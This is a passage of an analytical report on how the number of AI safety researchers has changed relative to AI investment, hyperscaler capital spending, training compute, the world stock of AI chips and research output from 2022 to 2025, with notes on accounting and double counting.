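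Public money elsewhere is too small to matter. Stanford HAI puts US government spending on AI contracts and grants at about $20.4 billion over the twelve years to 2024, and European commitments at about $3.7 billion.

A larger gap in the private investment series is the research that big companies fund from their own revenue. The series excludes Google DeepMind's budget, although the headcount includes its 30 technical safety FTEs. Some of the money start-ups raise also appears in the capital spending of the cloud companies whose computers they rent, so adding the two measures would count it twice.

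### Funding rounds in 2026

Quid's figures for 2026 will not be out until the next AI Index, which Our World in Data expects in April 2027. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray's *AI Quarterly Report Q1 2026* (2026), whose figures cover only venture capital, AI took 79 percent of the world's venture funding in the first quarter. The value of venture deals was about seven times that of a year earlier, mainly because OpenAI raised $122 billion in one round.

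That one round is larger than all the private investment in AI that Quid recorded for 2022. The safety field would have had to hire about 210 more researchers, a third of its 2025 size, to match it at the 2025 ratio of 1.74 technical FTEs per billion dollars. The quarter's acquisitions included a $250 billion SpaceX deal, worth more than all the AI acquisitions of 2025. If Quid counts that deal, the corporate total for 2026 will jump even though an acquisition adds no new money to the field.

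## Capital spending on data centres and chips since 2023

Private investment leaves out what the largest technology companies spend on AI from their own revenue. Much of that spending appears in their capital spending, or capex, the money a company spends on things it will use for years, such as buildings, servers and chips. The largest spenders are the hyperscalers, very large cloud or internet companies that build their own data centres. The usual list is Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and Google's parent company, Alphabet.

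### How capex appears in company accounts

When a company pays $600 for a server, the full $600 appears at once in its cash flow statement, under purchases of property and equipment. The income statement, which shows the company's profit, spreads the cost over the server's expected life as a yearly charge called depreciation. Microsoft spreads the cost of servers over six years, according to Epoch AI, so a $600 server would reduce its profit by $100 a year. Alphabet bought $91.4 billion of property and equipment in 2025 but charged only $21.1 billion of depreciation, according to *Alphabet Inc*, an edgar.tools web page that republishes the company's accounts.

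Companies also lease equipment. A finance lease is close to buying on credit, since the company uses the asset for most of its useful life and pays over time. It pays little cash at signing, so totals of cash purchases leave out the equipment. An operating lease is closer to ordinary rent, and capex figures normally exclude it.

The companies define capex differently in their results announcements. Microsoft includes new finance leases, Meta includes its repayments on old ones, and Alphabet and Oracle count only cash purchases. Epoch AI builds a consistent series from regulatory filings by adding cash purchases to new finance leases for all five companies.

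Capital spending became a popular measure of AI effort partly because listed American companies must report it every quarter, so nobody has to search for deals or guess the size of a funding round. Capital spending also covers Google's and Meta's own AI work. By the end of 2025 the five companies owned 71 percent of the AI computing capacity that Epoch AI tracks, up from 63 percent in early 2024.

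### Spending by company from 2021 to 2026

The table gives capex in billions of dollars. The Amazon figures count cash purchases and come from TickerLeague, a stock data site. The Alphabet figures come from its accounts. The others come from Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective*, a yearly review by the blogger Charles Fitzgerald. The review gives Microsoft's and Meta's totals for 2025 and their growth rates for earlier years, from which the earlier totals can be calculated. The 2026 row shows company guidance from October, which Fitzgerald (2026) collected in *Follow the CAPEX*.

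| Year | Amazon | Alphabet | Microsoft | Meta | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 61.1 | 24.6 | n/a | n/a | n/a |
| 2022 | 63.7 | 31.5 | 28.5 | over 28 | over 152 |
| 2023 | 52.7 | 32.3 | 41.3 | 28.0 | 154 |
| 2024 | 83.0 | 52.5 | 75.6 | 39.2 | 250 |
| 2025 | 131.8 | 91.4 | 118.0 | 72.2 | 413 |
| 2026 (guidance) | 220 | 195–205 | 170 | 135–145 | 720–740 |

Meta's 2022 figure is a minimum, because Platformonomics notes that the company cut its capex in 2023.

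Oracle is missing from the table because its earlier years are hard to compare, but it was a small spender until recently. In the year to May 2026, Oracle generated $32.0 billion from its operations and had free cash flow of minus $23.7 billion, which implies capex of about $55.7 billion.

Total capex barely changed in 2023, then rose by 62 percent in 2024 and 65 percent in 2025. Growth has been faster in 2026. The four companies in the table spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84 percent more than a year earlier. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4's release* had projected $770 billion for all five companies in 2026 and noted that analysts expected less. By the end of October, the five planned to spend up to $828 billion, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (2026).

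In May, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) predicted that AI capex worldwide would approach $1 trillion a year in 2026. The third-quarter figure is consistent with that prediction. Oracle spent $28 billion in its latest quarter, according to AlphaSense's *Oracle Corp Earnings*, which brought the five companies' combined spending to a yearly rate of about $950 billion. Some of that was not for AI, but other companies' AI spending would add to the total.

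### Why 70 percent a year is wrong for 2022 to 2025

Epoch AI estimates that hyperscaler capital spending is growing 72 percent a year, with a 90 percent interval of 66 to 78 percent. At 70 percent a year, spending would grow 4.9-fold in three years. The number of technical safety researchers doubled between 2022 and 2025, so the ratio of safety researchers to capital spending would fall to 41 percent of its starting value.

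1.7 × 1.7 × 1.7 = 4.9

2.0 / 4.9 = 0.41

Over the reference window, the four companies' capex rose to at most 2.7 times its 2022 total, reaching $413 billion in 2025. A multiple of 4.9 would require them to have spent only $84 billion in 2022, but Amazon and Alphabet alone spent $95 billion. Including Oracle would raise the multiple to at most 3.1, even if Oracle had spent nothing in 2022 and its $55.7 billion for the year to May 2026 were used as its 2025 figure.

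Epoch AI's rate is right for the period it covers, which starts in the second quarter of 2023, when Amazon and Meta were cutting back. It works well for 2023 to 2026, since this year's guidance is about 4.7 times the 2023 total, but applying it to 2022 is a mistake.

### Spending and staff at the same companies

Alphabet's headcount rose 4 percent during 2025, from 183,323 to 190,820, while its capex rose 74 percent. Capex per employee went from about $287,000 to $479,000. Apricitas' *America's $1T AI Gamble* found the same pattern across a group of technology companies, which cut about 20,000 jobs in a year while their physical assets grew by more than $215 billion.

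Total staff is a crude comparison because most employees at these companies do not work on AI. Amazon had about 1,576,000 employees at the end of 2025, a large part of them in warehouses. Research and development (R&D) expenses are closer to what a company spends on its technical staff, and Alphabet reports both R&D expenses and capital spending in billions of dollars.

| Alphabet | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
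|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capex | 24.6 | 31.5 | 32.3 | 52.5 | 91.4 |
| R&D expenses | 31.6 | 39.5 | 45.4 | 49.3 | 61.1 |
| Capex per dollar of R&D | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 1.07 | 1.50 |

Up to 2023, Alphabet spent more on R&D than on equipment and buildings (capex), and the gap was widening. Capex overtook R&D in 2024 and was 50% larger by 2025. The divergence between machines and people is probably wider than these figures suggest, because R&D expenses include some of the cost of the computers that researchers use, and pay per engineer has risen.

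The divergence began in 2023 at Microsoft, which raised its capital spending by 45 percent that year, and in 2024 at Alphabet. Microsoft was OpenAI's main partner and saw the demand first. Platformonomics notes that Google took more than a year after ChatGPT's release to speed up its building.

Combined staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind may have grown faster than capital spending, by a factor of up to 3.9, but total NeurIPS registrations and the AI share of American LinkedIn members grew much more slowly.

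### Why spending outran hiring

The immediate cause was demand for chips. Epoch AI reports that Nvidia's AI-related sales more than quadrupled in 2023, while the four hyperscalers' total capex hardly changed. Some of those chips went to other buyers, but the hyperscalers must also have shifted money from ordinary servers, warehouses and offices to AI. Total capex is therefore a poor measure of when the boom began, because it rose only once AI spending had become too large to fund by cutting other things.

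Companies also wanted to train larger models. According to Epoch AI, the computing used in the largest training runs has grown four- to fivefold a year, while chips have become only about 30 percent more cost-effective a year. The hardware bill for these runs must therefore have roughly tripled annually. The number of people who design a run does not have to grow nearly as fast.

Serving users is expensive as well. An ordinary web service costs little more to run when another person uses it, but every chatbot answer takes up time on a chip. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and a company growing that fast needs far more machines within months. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025.

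Chips are also quicker to add than researchers. A company with enough money can order tens of thousands of chips in a quarter, whereas training a new researcher takes years.

### Technical safety researchers per billion dollars of capex

From 2022 to 2025, the number of technical safety FTEs grew by a factor of 2.0 and the four companies' capex by a factor of at most 2.73, so the ratio of FTEs to capex fell by at most 27 percent. There were about 2.0 technical safety FTEs per billion dollars of capex in 2022 and 1.5 in 2025. With steady hiring in between, the ratio reached 2.4 in 2023, then fell by 41 percent over the next two years.

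The result changes with the version of capex.

| Denominator | 2022, $ billion | 2025, $ billion | Growth multiple | Change in safety share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed growth of 70% a year | n/a | n/a | 4.9 | −59% |
| Four companies, with only Amazon's cloud business | 115 or more | 378 | 3.3 or less | −39% or less |
| Four companies | 152 or more | 413 | 2.7 or less | −27% or less |
| Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft, cash purchases only | 119 | 288 | 2.4 | −17% |

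The last row uses edgar.tools data for Microsoft's fiscal years, which end in June. Microsoft's capex grew 2.7-fold on this basis, but 4.1-fold in calendar years with finance leases included. Those leases came to $29 billion in 2025, about a quarter of Microsoft's total, so a chart of cash purchases understates how fast the company was building.

McAleese's count of all safety work grew by a factor of 2.75 and so kept pace with the four companies' capex. Donations to safety grew roughly fivefold, rising from about 73 cents per $1,000 of capex to $1.34.

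Keeping the 2025 ratio would be much harder in 2026. If capex meets the companies' guidance, the number of technical safety FTEs would have to rise from 600 to about 1,050 in one year. At its usual growth rate, it would reach about 760.

### Spending that is not for AI research

Amazon's capex includes delivery vans, warehouses and a satellite constellation. Amazon Web Services (AWS), its cloud business, accounted for 72 percent of the total in 2025, and Platformonomics complains that analysts often attribute the rest to data centres too. Microsoft's capex also includes facilities and computers for its sales, support and administrative staff.

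No company states how much of its capex is for AI. Amazon attributes most of its $50.7 billion increase in 2025 to AI, which is plausible because AWS accounted for about $43 billion of it. AI's share of total capex is harder to establish. Let N be the four companies' yearly non-AI capex, and suppose it did not change between 2022 and 2025.

growth multiple of AI capex = (413 − N) / (152 − N)

If non-AI spending (N) was $50 billion, AI capex grew by a factor of 3.6. If N was $100 billion, it grew by a factor of 6.0, and the ratio of technical safety to AI capex fell by two thirds. Total capex therefore overstates the level of AI capex but understates its growth, so the 27 percent fall in the ratio is probably an underestimate.

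Even the AI part of capital spending mostly does not go to research. Epoch AI estimates that the five AI developers with the most compute, including the AI divisions of Google and Meta, used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Google has said that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business. Outside estimates for mid-2025 suggest that about half of Meta's went to the systems that choose posts and advertisements. A chip that ranks Instagram videos counts as much in capex as one that trains a new model. This makes capex a seriously flawed denominator for comparing safety research with capability research, though the flaw is smaller when measuring how widely companies are deploying AI.

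### Spending that capex misses

Rented buildings are the largest omission from capex figures. Particle.news' *Microsoft and Meta Add Nearly $50 Billion Each in Future Data-Center Leases*, a summary of a Bloomberg analysis, puts Oracle's future lease obligations at $261 billion, Microsoft's at $155 billion and Meta's at $104 billion. These payments are spread over many years, so they can't be compared directly with a single year's capex.

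Meta's data centres in Louisiana belong to a separate company, of which Meta owns 20 percent. The project will cost $27 billion, more than a third of Meta's 2025 capex. Meta has committed to renting the buildings, but it will book the rent as an operating cost, so the rent will never count as capex.

Accounting choices can change the total even when companies build the same amount. BTW Media reports that Microsoft will assume from its 2027 fiscal year that data centres last 25 years instead of 15. A lease normally counts as a finance lease if it covers most of the asset's life. A 15-year lease covers all of a 15-year life but only 60 percent of a 25-year one, so some leases may become operating leases and drop out of a measure like Epoch AI's.

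### Assets that last for years

Capex measures spending over a year, while the safety headcount measures how many people are working at a given time. A server bought in 2023 and still running in 2025 appears only in the 2023 capex figure. Alphabet's capex rose 74 percent in 2025, while the value of its property and equipment after depreciation rose 44 percent, from $171 billion to $247 billion.

Depreciation roughly measures how much equipment a company uses up in a year. Alphabet's grew from $13.5 billion in 2022 to $21.1 billion in 2025, a factor of 1.57. Technical safety gained 28 percent relative to Alphabet's depreciation but lost 31 percent relative to its capex. Depreciation lags behind capital spending, however, because a data centre adds nothing to it until the building opens.

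Apricitas puts the physical assets of its group of technology companies at nearly $700 billion, more than double their level before ChatGPT. Technical safety grew by a similar factor, so its share changed little when the AI field is measured by its stock of equipment. As with private investment, a boom raises spending first, and the stock will keep rising for some time even if spending stops growing.

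### One dollar counted more than once

Capex alone counts each server once, in the accounts of the company that owns it. Adding capex to private investment to get total spending on AI can count the same server twice.

Suppose an investor puts one dollar into Anthropic. Quid records a dollar of private investment. Anthropic pays the dollar to AWS for computing. AWS spends part of it on electricity and staff and, say, 60 cents on chips for a new data centre, which Amazon reports as capex. Adding private investment to capex gives $1.60, although only one dollar came in from outside. Including Anthropic's computing bill would bring the total to $2.60.

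The investor may also be the cloud company itself. If Amazon supplies the dollar, it gets the same dollar back as cloud revenue, and companies cite growing cloud revenue to justify more capex.

The overlap is hard to subtract because the payments fall in different years. AWS usually buys chips first and recovers the cost from customers later, so a dollar of capex in 2025 may correspond to a dollar raised in a 2027 funding round.

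Oracle says that by mid-2026 its customers had prepaid for or supplied $75 billion of hardware under large AI contracts. When a customer prepays, Oracle buys the chips with the customer's money and reports the spending as its own capex. According to AlphaSense, Oracle expects capex of $90 billion to $95 billion in the year to May 2027, or no more than $70 billion after subtracting prepayments. Customers would therefore cover at least $20 billion. If a customer raised that money from investors, it has already been counted as private investment. When a customer buys the chips and supplies them to Oracle, they run in Oracle's data centres but do not count towards its capex.

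The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in November, describes the financing of AI as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". The Bank worries that trouble in one part of the financial system will spread more easily to others. The same links mean that private investment and capex are not independent measures of the field. If investors stopped funding AI companies, those companies could not pay their cloud bills, the cloud companies would order fewer chips, and both measures would fall.

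Borrowing has made capex more sensitive to investors' mood. Cash capex at the five companies has been growing by about 70 percent a year, while their operating cash flow has been growing by 23 percent. Epoch AI projected that capex would equal operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. Beyond that point, the companies have to draw on savings, borrow or sell shares. The Bank of England expects hyperscalers to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as in 2025 (Morningstar, *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat*, 2026). It estimates their potential exposure at slightly more than $4 trillion, including debt, leases, purchase commitments and guarantees (EconoTimes, *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure*, 2026).

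Shareholders have started to object. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that fears about the spending helped wipe $1 trillion in October from the value of the Nasdaq 100, an index of large, mostly technology companies. If the companies doing the spending responded by halving their capex, the ratio of safety researchers to capex would double with no change in the number of safety researchers.

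## Training compute and the world's stock of AI chips

Capital spending shows what companies pay for hardware, but a dollar spent on AI chips bought more than twice as much computing in 2025 as in 2023. Counting compute directly avoids the problem of changing prices.

Compute can mean three quantities. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train one model. Company capacity is the combined computing power of the chips available to a developer such as OpenAI. The world stock is the combined computing power of all the AI chips sold so far. Epoch AI estimates each one differently, and they have grown at different rates.

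### Operations used to train the largest models

When a developer reveals its hardware, Epoch AI can calculate training compute directly.

training compute = chips × peak operations per second × seconds of training × utilisation

Utilisation is the fraction of their peak speed that chips reach in practice, which is below 100 percent because they spend time waiting for data. For large runs it is typically 30 to 50 percent, according to Epoch AI. Suppose a developer runs 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, for 100 days. At 40 percent utilisation the run takes 3.5 × 10^26 operations, and at 30 to 50 percent it takes between 2.6 × 10^26 and 4.3 × 10^26. For comparison, Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 operations.

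Training compute is hardest to estimate for the most capable models. Their developers usually disclose too little for this calculation, so Epoch AI infers the compute from benchmark scores, using models of known compute for comparison. If a developer finds a way to get the same score with less compute, this method will probably give too high a figure. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* labels each estimate by how far off it might be. A "confident" estimate should be right to within a factor of 3, a "likely" one within a factor of 10 and a "speculative" one within a factor of 30.

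Errors of that size matter less for a trend that has multiplied compute by about 10,000 since 2020. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, training compute for the leading language models has grown fivefold a year, with a 90 percent interval of four- to sixfold. Series that start in 2010 and include other kinds of models show slightly slower growth, at 4.1 times a year in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) and 4.4 times a year in another Epoch AI dataset.

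Training compute that grows fivefold a year grows 125-fold in three years. The number of technical safety researchers roughly doubled between 2022 and 2025, so the ratio of researchers to training compute fell about 63-fold. The low and high ends of the interval for compute growth give falls of 32-fold and 108-fold. The trend is least certain in its last year, because Epoch AI has little data on closed models after early 2025.

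Training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year, which explains most of the growth in training compute. Part of the extra money pays for longer training runs, whose length has grown about 1.4-fold a year. Epoch AI expects developers to have little reason to train for more than about nine months, a limit they would reach around 2027 on current trends. Training compute may then grow more slowly even if the industry's growth doesn't slow.

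Training compute is a poor measure of the whole field because it describes a single project. If ten more companies each trained a model half the size of the largest, the record would not change. Training compute also leaves out smaller experiments, which took most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

### Computing capacity at the leading developers

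OpenAI rents its chips from cloud companies and does not publish how many it uses. But it has disclosed the electrical power of the data centres, which was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes how to convert this power into a number of chips.

Newer chips do more work per watt, so the computing OpenAI gets from a given amount of power depends on which chips it rents. Epoch AI assumes that the chips added each year match the mix Nvidia was selling, with a delay of half a quarter to two quarters for installation. It then divides the power by what each type of chip draws, including the rest of the server and other equipment. On this basis, an H100 draws about 1,450 watts, and the newer GB200, which does the work of about 2.5 H100s, draws about 2,090. The GB200 therefore supplies about 76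 percent more computing per watt.

By this method, OpenAI had about 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023, 386,000 a year later and 1.74 million at the end of 2025. Its computing capacity grew 17-fold over those two years, while its electrical power grew 9.5-fold.

The 2023 figure is the least reliable. OpenAI seems to have rounded its disclosures to the nearest 0.1 gigawatts, so the true figure could be between 0.15 and 0.25 gigawatts. That alone would put the two-year growth multiple between about 14 and 23. Epoch AI gives a 10 percent chance that OpenAI's totals also include cooling and other building power. If so, the 2025 capacity was only a little over a million.

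OpenAI's spending provides a separate estimate of its computing capacity. It reportedly paid $16.3 billion for cloud computing in 2025, which at hourly chip prices would rent 1.64 million H100-equivalents, close to the estimate from power. The same method gives 506,000 for 2024, about a third more than the power estimate. Based on spending, OpenAI's capacity grew 3.2-fold in 2025, compared with 4.5-fold based on power.

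Epoch AI has published estimates for four other developers, mostly with wider ranges.

| Developer | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | 90% interval, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 386,000 | 1,743,000 | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | n/a | 1,583,000 | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 209,000 | 1,190,000 | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | n/a | 996,000 | 0.61–1.64 million |
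| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | n/a | 615,000 | 0.55–0.70 million |

The estimate of Anthropic's growth is doubtful. The 2024 figure is based on Anthropic's reported cloud bill, while the 2025 figure is based on a memo in which OpenAI, a competitor, told its own investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. Estimated capacity rose 5.7-fold, but the cloud bill rose only 2.7-fold, from $2.5 billion to $6.8 billion. Part of the estimated rise may come from the change of method, although Anthropic may also have added most of its capacity late in the year.

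None of these series has a figure for 2022. From the end of 2023 to the end of 2025, the number of technical safety researchers grew about 1.6-fold at its reference rate, so the number per OpenAI H100-equivalent fell about 11-fold. OpenAI's staff grew about 3.8-fold over roughly the same period, so its number of employees per H100-equivalent also fell, by about 4.5-fold. Almost any group of people shrinks relative to chips over this period, so a falling ratio does not by itself mean that companies neglected safety.

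### Counting the AI chips sold worldwide

Epoch AI estimates the world stock by adding up chip sales. It converts each chip to H100-equivalents by its peak speed at arithmetic on 8-bit numbers, a low-precision format common in AI work. An H100 can do 1,979 trillion such operations per second. Google's seventh-generation chip is about 2.3 times as fast, so it counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents.

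Nvidia supplies over 60 percent of the total. It reports its revenue from AI computing products each quarter but not the number of chips sold. Epoch AI divides this revenue among chip models, using what Nvidia's managers tell investors, and then divides each model's revenue by its estimated price. If a model brought in $25 billion in a quarter at $25,000 per chip, Nvidia would have sold about a million of them.

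Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million chips of the H100's generation and 3 million of the next, called Blackwell, not counting China. Epoch AI's method gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million. Using Huang's figures instead would add about 0.9 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 5 percent of the world stock.

The other estimates are rougher. Epoch AI estimates the number of Google's chips from the revenue of Broadcom, which helps produce them, and from a model of what each chip costs to make. For Huawei's chips, it relies on outside analysts. In *AI Chip Sales*, Epoch AI puts most of its estimates within a factor of about 1.5 in either direction, and is least confident about Amazon's chips.

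The published total was 0.28 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2022 and 17.07 million in the last quarter of 2025. The 2025 figure is incomplete because Nvidia's accounts at the time ran only to late October. Epoch AI later estimated that about 20 million had been sold by the end of 2025. Buyers had not installed all of these chips, and between 12 and 16 million were probably running. The total also includes retired chips, but this matters little because more than 90 percent of the 2025 stock dates from 2024 or later.

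Growth has continued in 2026. By November the largest known data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, had a capacity of about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, nearly as much as Epoch AI's total for the whole world at the end of 2023.

### Why computing capacity outgrows spending

Each generation of chips costs more than the last, but performance rises by much more than price. In constant dollars, Nvidia's recent GB300 costs about 5.5 times what its P100 cost in 2016 and delivers about 200 times the performance, so a dollar buys about 37 times as much of it.

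Epoch AI found that the performance per dollar of chips bought between 2023 and 2025 rose 49 percent a year (90 percent interval 36 to 66 percent), compared with about 30 percent a year historically. It barely improved until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Blackwell chips.

In the same data, part of the growth in capacity comes from higher spending. Buyers spent about $39 billion in 2023 and $196 billion in 2025 on the chips Epoch AI tracks, both in 2025 dollars.

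growth in capacity sold = growth in spending × growth in performance per dollar

5.0 × 2.35 = 11.8

Spending on AI chips also grew faster than the hyperscalers' total capital spending, which rose 2.7-fold over the same two years.

Technical safety grew about 1.6-fold between 2023 and 2025, so it shrank 3.2-fold relative to spending on chips and 7.4-fold relative to the computing capacity sold. The second drop is larger because chips improved. A company that kept its spending and staff constant would therefore still lower the safety share on a compute measure. This is a flaw in the measure unless more computing makes AI systems more dangerous regardless of its cost, which is reasonable to believe.

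Some of the measured improvement in performance per dollar may come from how the chips are priced. Google and Amazon design their own chips, and Epoch AI prices these at roughly what the companies pay manufacturers, while Nvidia's prices include its large profit margin. A shift towards Google's chips therefore looks like an improvement even if an outside customer would not get a better deal.

### Technical safety researchers per million H100-equivalents

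The table divides McAleese's technical headcounts, again assuming steady growth in between, by the published world stock at the end of each year.

| Year | World stock, million H100-equivalents | Growth in the year | Technical safety FTEs | FTEs per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 0.28 | n/a | 300 | 1,071 |
| 2023 | 1.57 | 5.6x | 378 | 241 |
| 2024 | 6.88 | 4.4x | 476 | 69 |
| 2025 | 17.07 | 2.5x | 600 | 35 |

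Technical safety FTEs per million H100-equivalents fell about 30-fold, while FTEs per dollar of private investment fell 34 percent.

A second calculation gives a smaller fall. Epoch AI fitted a curve to the chips sold each quarter since 2022 and found growth of 3.3 times a year. That is 36-fold growth over three years, so the ratio fell 18-fold. The 90 percent interval for the growth rate is 2.7 to 4.1, which would imply a fall of between 10-fold and 34-fold.

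The two results differ mainly because the published stock starts from zero in January 2022. Nvidia had been selling the A100, the H100's predecessor, since June 2020, and Google's chips enter the series only at the end of 2022. The missing chips were a large part of the real stock in 2022 but a negligible part in 2025, so leaving them out overstates growth.

Nobody has counted the missing chips, but 0.2 million H100-equivalents would close the gap. The 2022 stock would then be 0.48 million, the growth multiple would be 36, and the ratio would have fallen 18-fold. That number of missing chips is plausible because it equals about 630,000 A100s, and Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about 700,000 in 2022 alone. If half as many older chips were missing, the ratio would have fallen 23-fold.

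Completing the data for the last quarter of 2025 has the opposite effect. With 20 million H100-equivalents in 2025 and no older chips, the fall is 36-fold, but adding back 0.1 to 0.2 million older chips reduces it to between 21- and 26-fold. A range of 18- to 30-fold is therefore fair. For all safety work, which grew by a factor of 2.75, the fall is between 13- and 22-fold.

Measuring chips by their peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic ignores their memory and how quickly they can exchange data with other chips, both of which affect how well they run large models. Epoch AI's *AI chips* includes a November 2026 finding that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while capacity in 8-bit operations grew 2.6-fold. The safety share would fall even faster if measured in a unit that accounted for memory and data exchange.

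The fall has slowed because the stock grew 5.6-fold in 2023 but about threefold in 2025, using the complete total. According to Epoch AI, quarterly chip sales measured in computing power grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may reflect a gap between chip generations. Even at the slower rate, technical safety would have to grow 2.5-fold a year to keep up, and it has been growing by about a quarter a year.

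### Chips that the leading companies do not use

Epoch AI's median estimates for the five leading developers add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. That is 38 percent of the chips in operation if 16 million were running, and about half if 12 million were. OpenAI and Anthropic together had about 18 percent of the 16 million.

The leading developers hold so few of the world's AI chips partly because the chips have many other uses. They serve cloud customers and run the systems that rank posts and advertisements. Smaller companies use them to train their own language models, and many firms use them to run models whose weights anyone can download. Others use them for image and video generation, biology or robotics.

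The world stock of AI chips therefore has the same flaw as capital spending for anyone comparing safety work with the development of the most capable models. It may also understate how fast that development has grown. OpenAI's capacity grew 17-fold from the end of 2023 to the end of 2025, while the world stock grew 11- to 13-fold. Over those two years, the ratio of technical safety researchers to OpenAI's capacity fell 11-fold, and the ratio to the world stock fell 7- or 8-fold. However, the world stock is easier to estimate and has a figure for 2022.

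The two measures may eventually move together. In Epoch AI's illustration, the top two companies start with 20 percent of the world's compute and grow a third faster than the total. Their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80 percent within five. After that, their capacity could hardly grow faster than the world's. Spending so far in 2026 fits the early part of this path. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

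### Compute used for safety research

A safety share with the same unit in the numerator and denominator would divide the compute used for safety research by all compute, either at one company or worldwide. This share could have risen even while the number of safety researchers per chip fell sharply.

Companies could probably work out the share of their compute that goes to safety research from their records of who used which chips, but they would first have to define safety research. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests is safety work and also part of making a product. A filter that checks every conversation for misuse could use a great deal of compute without being research. A company that counted both the training and the filter would report a much higher share than one that counted only its alignment team's experiments.

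The best-known public number is OpenAI's 20 percent compute pledge, made in July 2023 to Superalignment, a new team led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled for compute. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had never delivered the promised compute and had repeatedly turned down requests for chips.

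Even if OpenAI had kept the pledge, it would have covered only a small part of the company's later capacity. The pledge was for 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and the company's capacity roughly quadrupled each year after that. OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2023 is a rough stand-in for the secured compute, and 20 percent of it is about 21,000 H100-equivalents, or 1.2 percent of what OpenAI had two years later. "Secured" may have included chips on order. If it covered everything OpenAI had by the end of 2024, the pledge was for about 77,000 H100-equivalents, or 4.4 percent of the 2025 capacity.

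No leading developer appears to have published a figure for safety's share of its compute in 2025 or 2026. Epoch AI's estimates of the five companies' compute use include research, training and running models for customers, but have no separate category for safety. The 5 percent in Gan's model is an assumption, so it cannot substitute for a published figure.

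## The same safety counts divided by each measure

McAleese's headcount for technical safety grew by a factor of 1.77 between 2022 and 2025 on his fitted curve, and by a factor of 2.0 between his two separate estimates. His headcount for all safety work grew by a factor of 2.75 over the same period.

### Sixteen measures from 2022 to 2025

The table shows how the safety share changed on each measure for each of these three multiples. Two of the series are new. The first is the number of papers accepted at Silva and Oduro's ten conferences, which rose from 8,633 in 2022 to 20,160 in 2025. The second is the combined capital spending of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, which rose from $162 billion to $448 billion over the same years, according to Voronoi's *Big Tech AI Spending Over Time*.

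The two degree series end in 2024, so the table compares them with two years of safety growth at the same yearly rates (1.46, 1.59 and 1.96). The rows run from the largest rise to the largest fall, based on the middle safety count.

| Measure of the field | Growth multiple | Technical, fitted (1.77) | Technical, reference (2.0) | All safety (2.75) | Sign flips? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock of AI PhDs, US and Canada | 1.52 | +16% | +31% | +80% | no |
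| New AI PhDs, US and Canada (to 2024) | 1.22 | +20% | +30% | +61% | no |
| Staff of three leading companies, if Google's did not grow | 1.6 | +10% | +25% | +71% | no |
| NeurIPS registrations | 1.71 | +3% | +17% | +60% | no |
| AI talent as a share of US LinkedIn members | below 1.75 | above +1% | above +14% | above +57% | no |
| NeurIPS main-track submissions | 2.07 | −15% | −3% | +33% | yes |
| US master's degrees in AI-related subjects (to 2024) | 1.82 | −20% | −13% | +8% | yes |
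| Corporate investment | 2.30 | −23% | −13% | +20% | yes |
| Accepted papers, ten conferences | 2.34 | −24% | −14% | +18% | yes |
| NeurIPS in-person registrations | 2.44 | −28% | −18% | +13% | yes |
| Capital spending, five companies | 2.77 | −36% | −28% | −1% | no |
| Private investment | 3.05 | −42% | −34% | −10% | no |
| Staff of three leading companies | 3.9 | −55% | −49% | −30% | no |
| Staff of OpenAI and Anthropic | 9.3 | −81% | −79% | −71% | no |
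| World stock of AI chips | about 36 | −95% | −94% | −92% | no |
| Training compute of the largest models | about 125 | −99% | −98% | −98% | no |

Safety's share of the field rises on every safety count if the field measure grew by less than a factor of 1.77 over the three years, and falls on every count if it grew by more than a factor of 2.75. The choice of safety count affects whether the share rises or falls only for the five measures in between. The choice of denominator matters far more, because growth differs by a factor of about 80 across the field measures and only about 1.6 across the three safety counts.

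Some of the sign flips deserve less weight. The count of all safety work rises fastest because it includes policy staff, who grew from 100 to 500. Few policy analysts submit papers to NeurIPS or attend it, so their growth is weak evidence of safety's place in machine learning research. For papers, submissions and conference attendance, the technical columns are the fairer comparison, and they show the share falling by 3 to 28 percent. Corporate investment pays for lawyers and lobbyists as well as researchers, so it makes more sense to compare it with all safety work.

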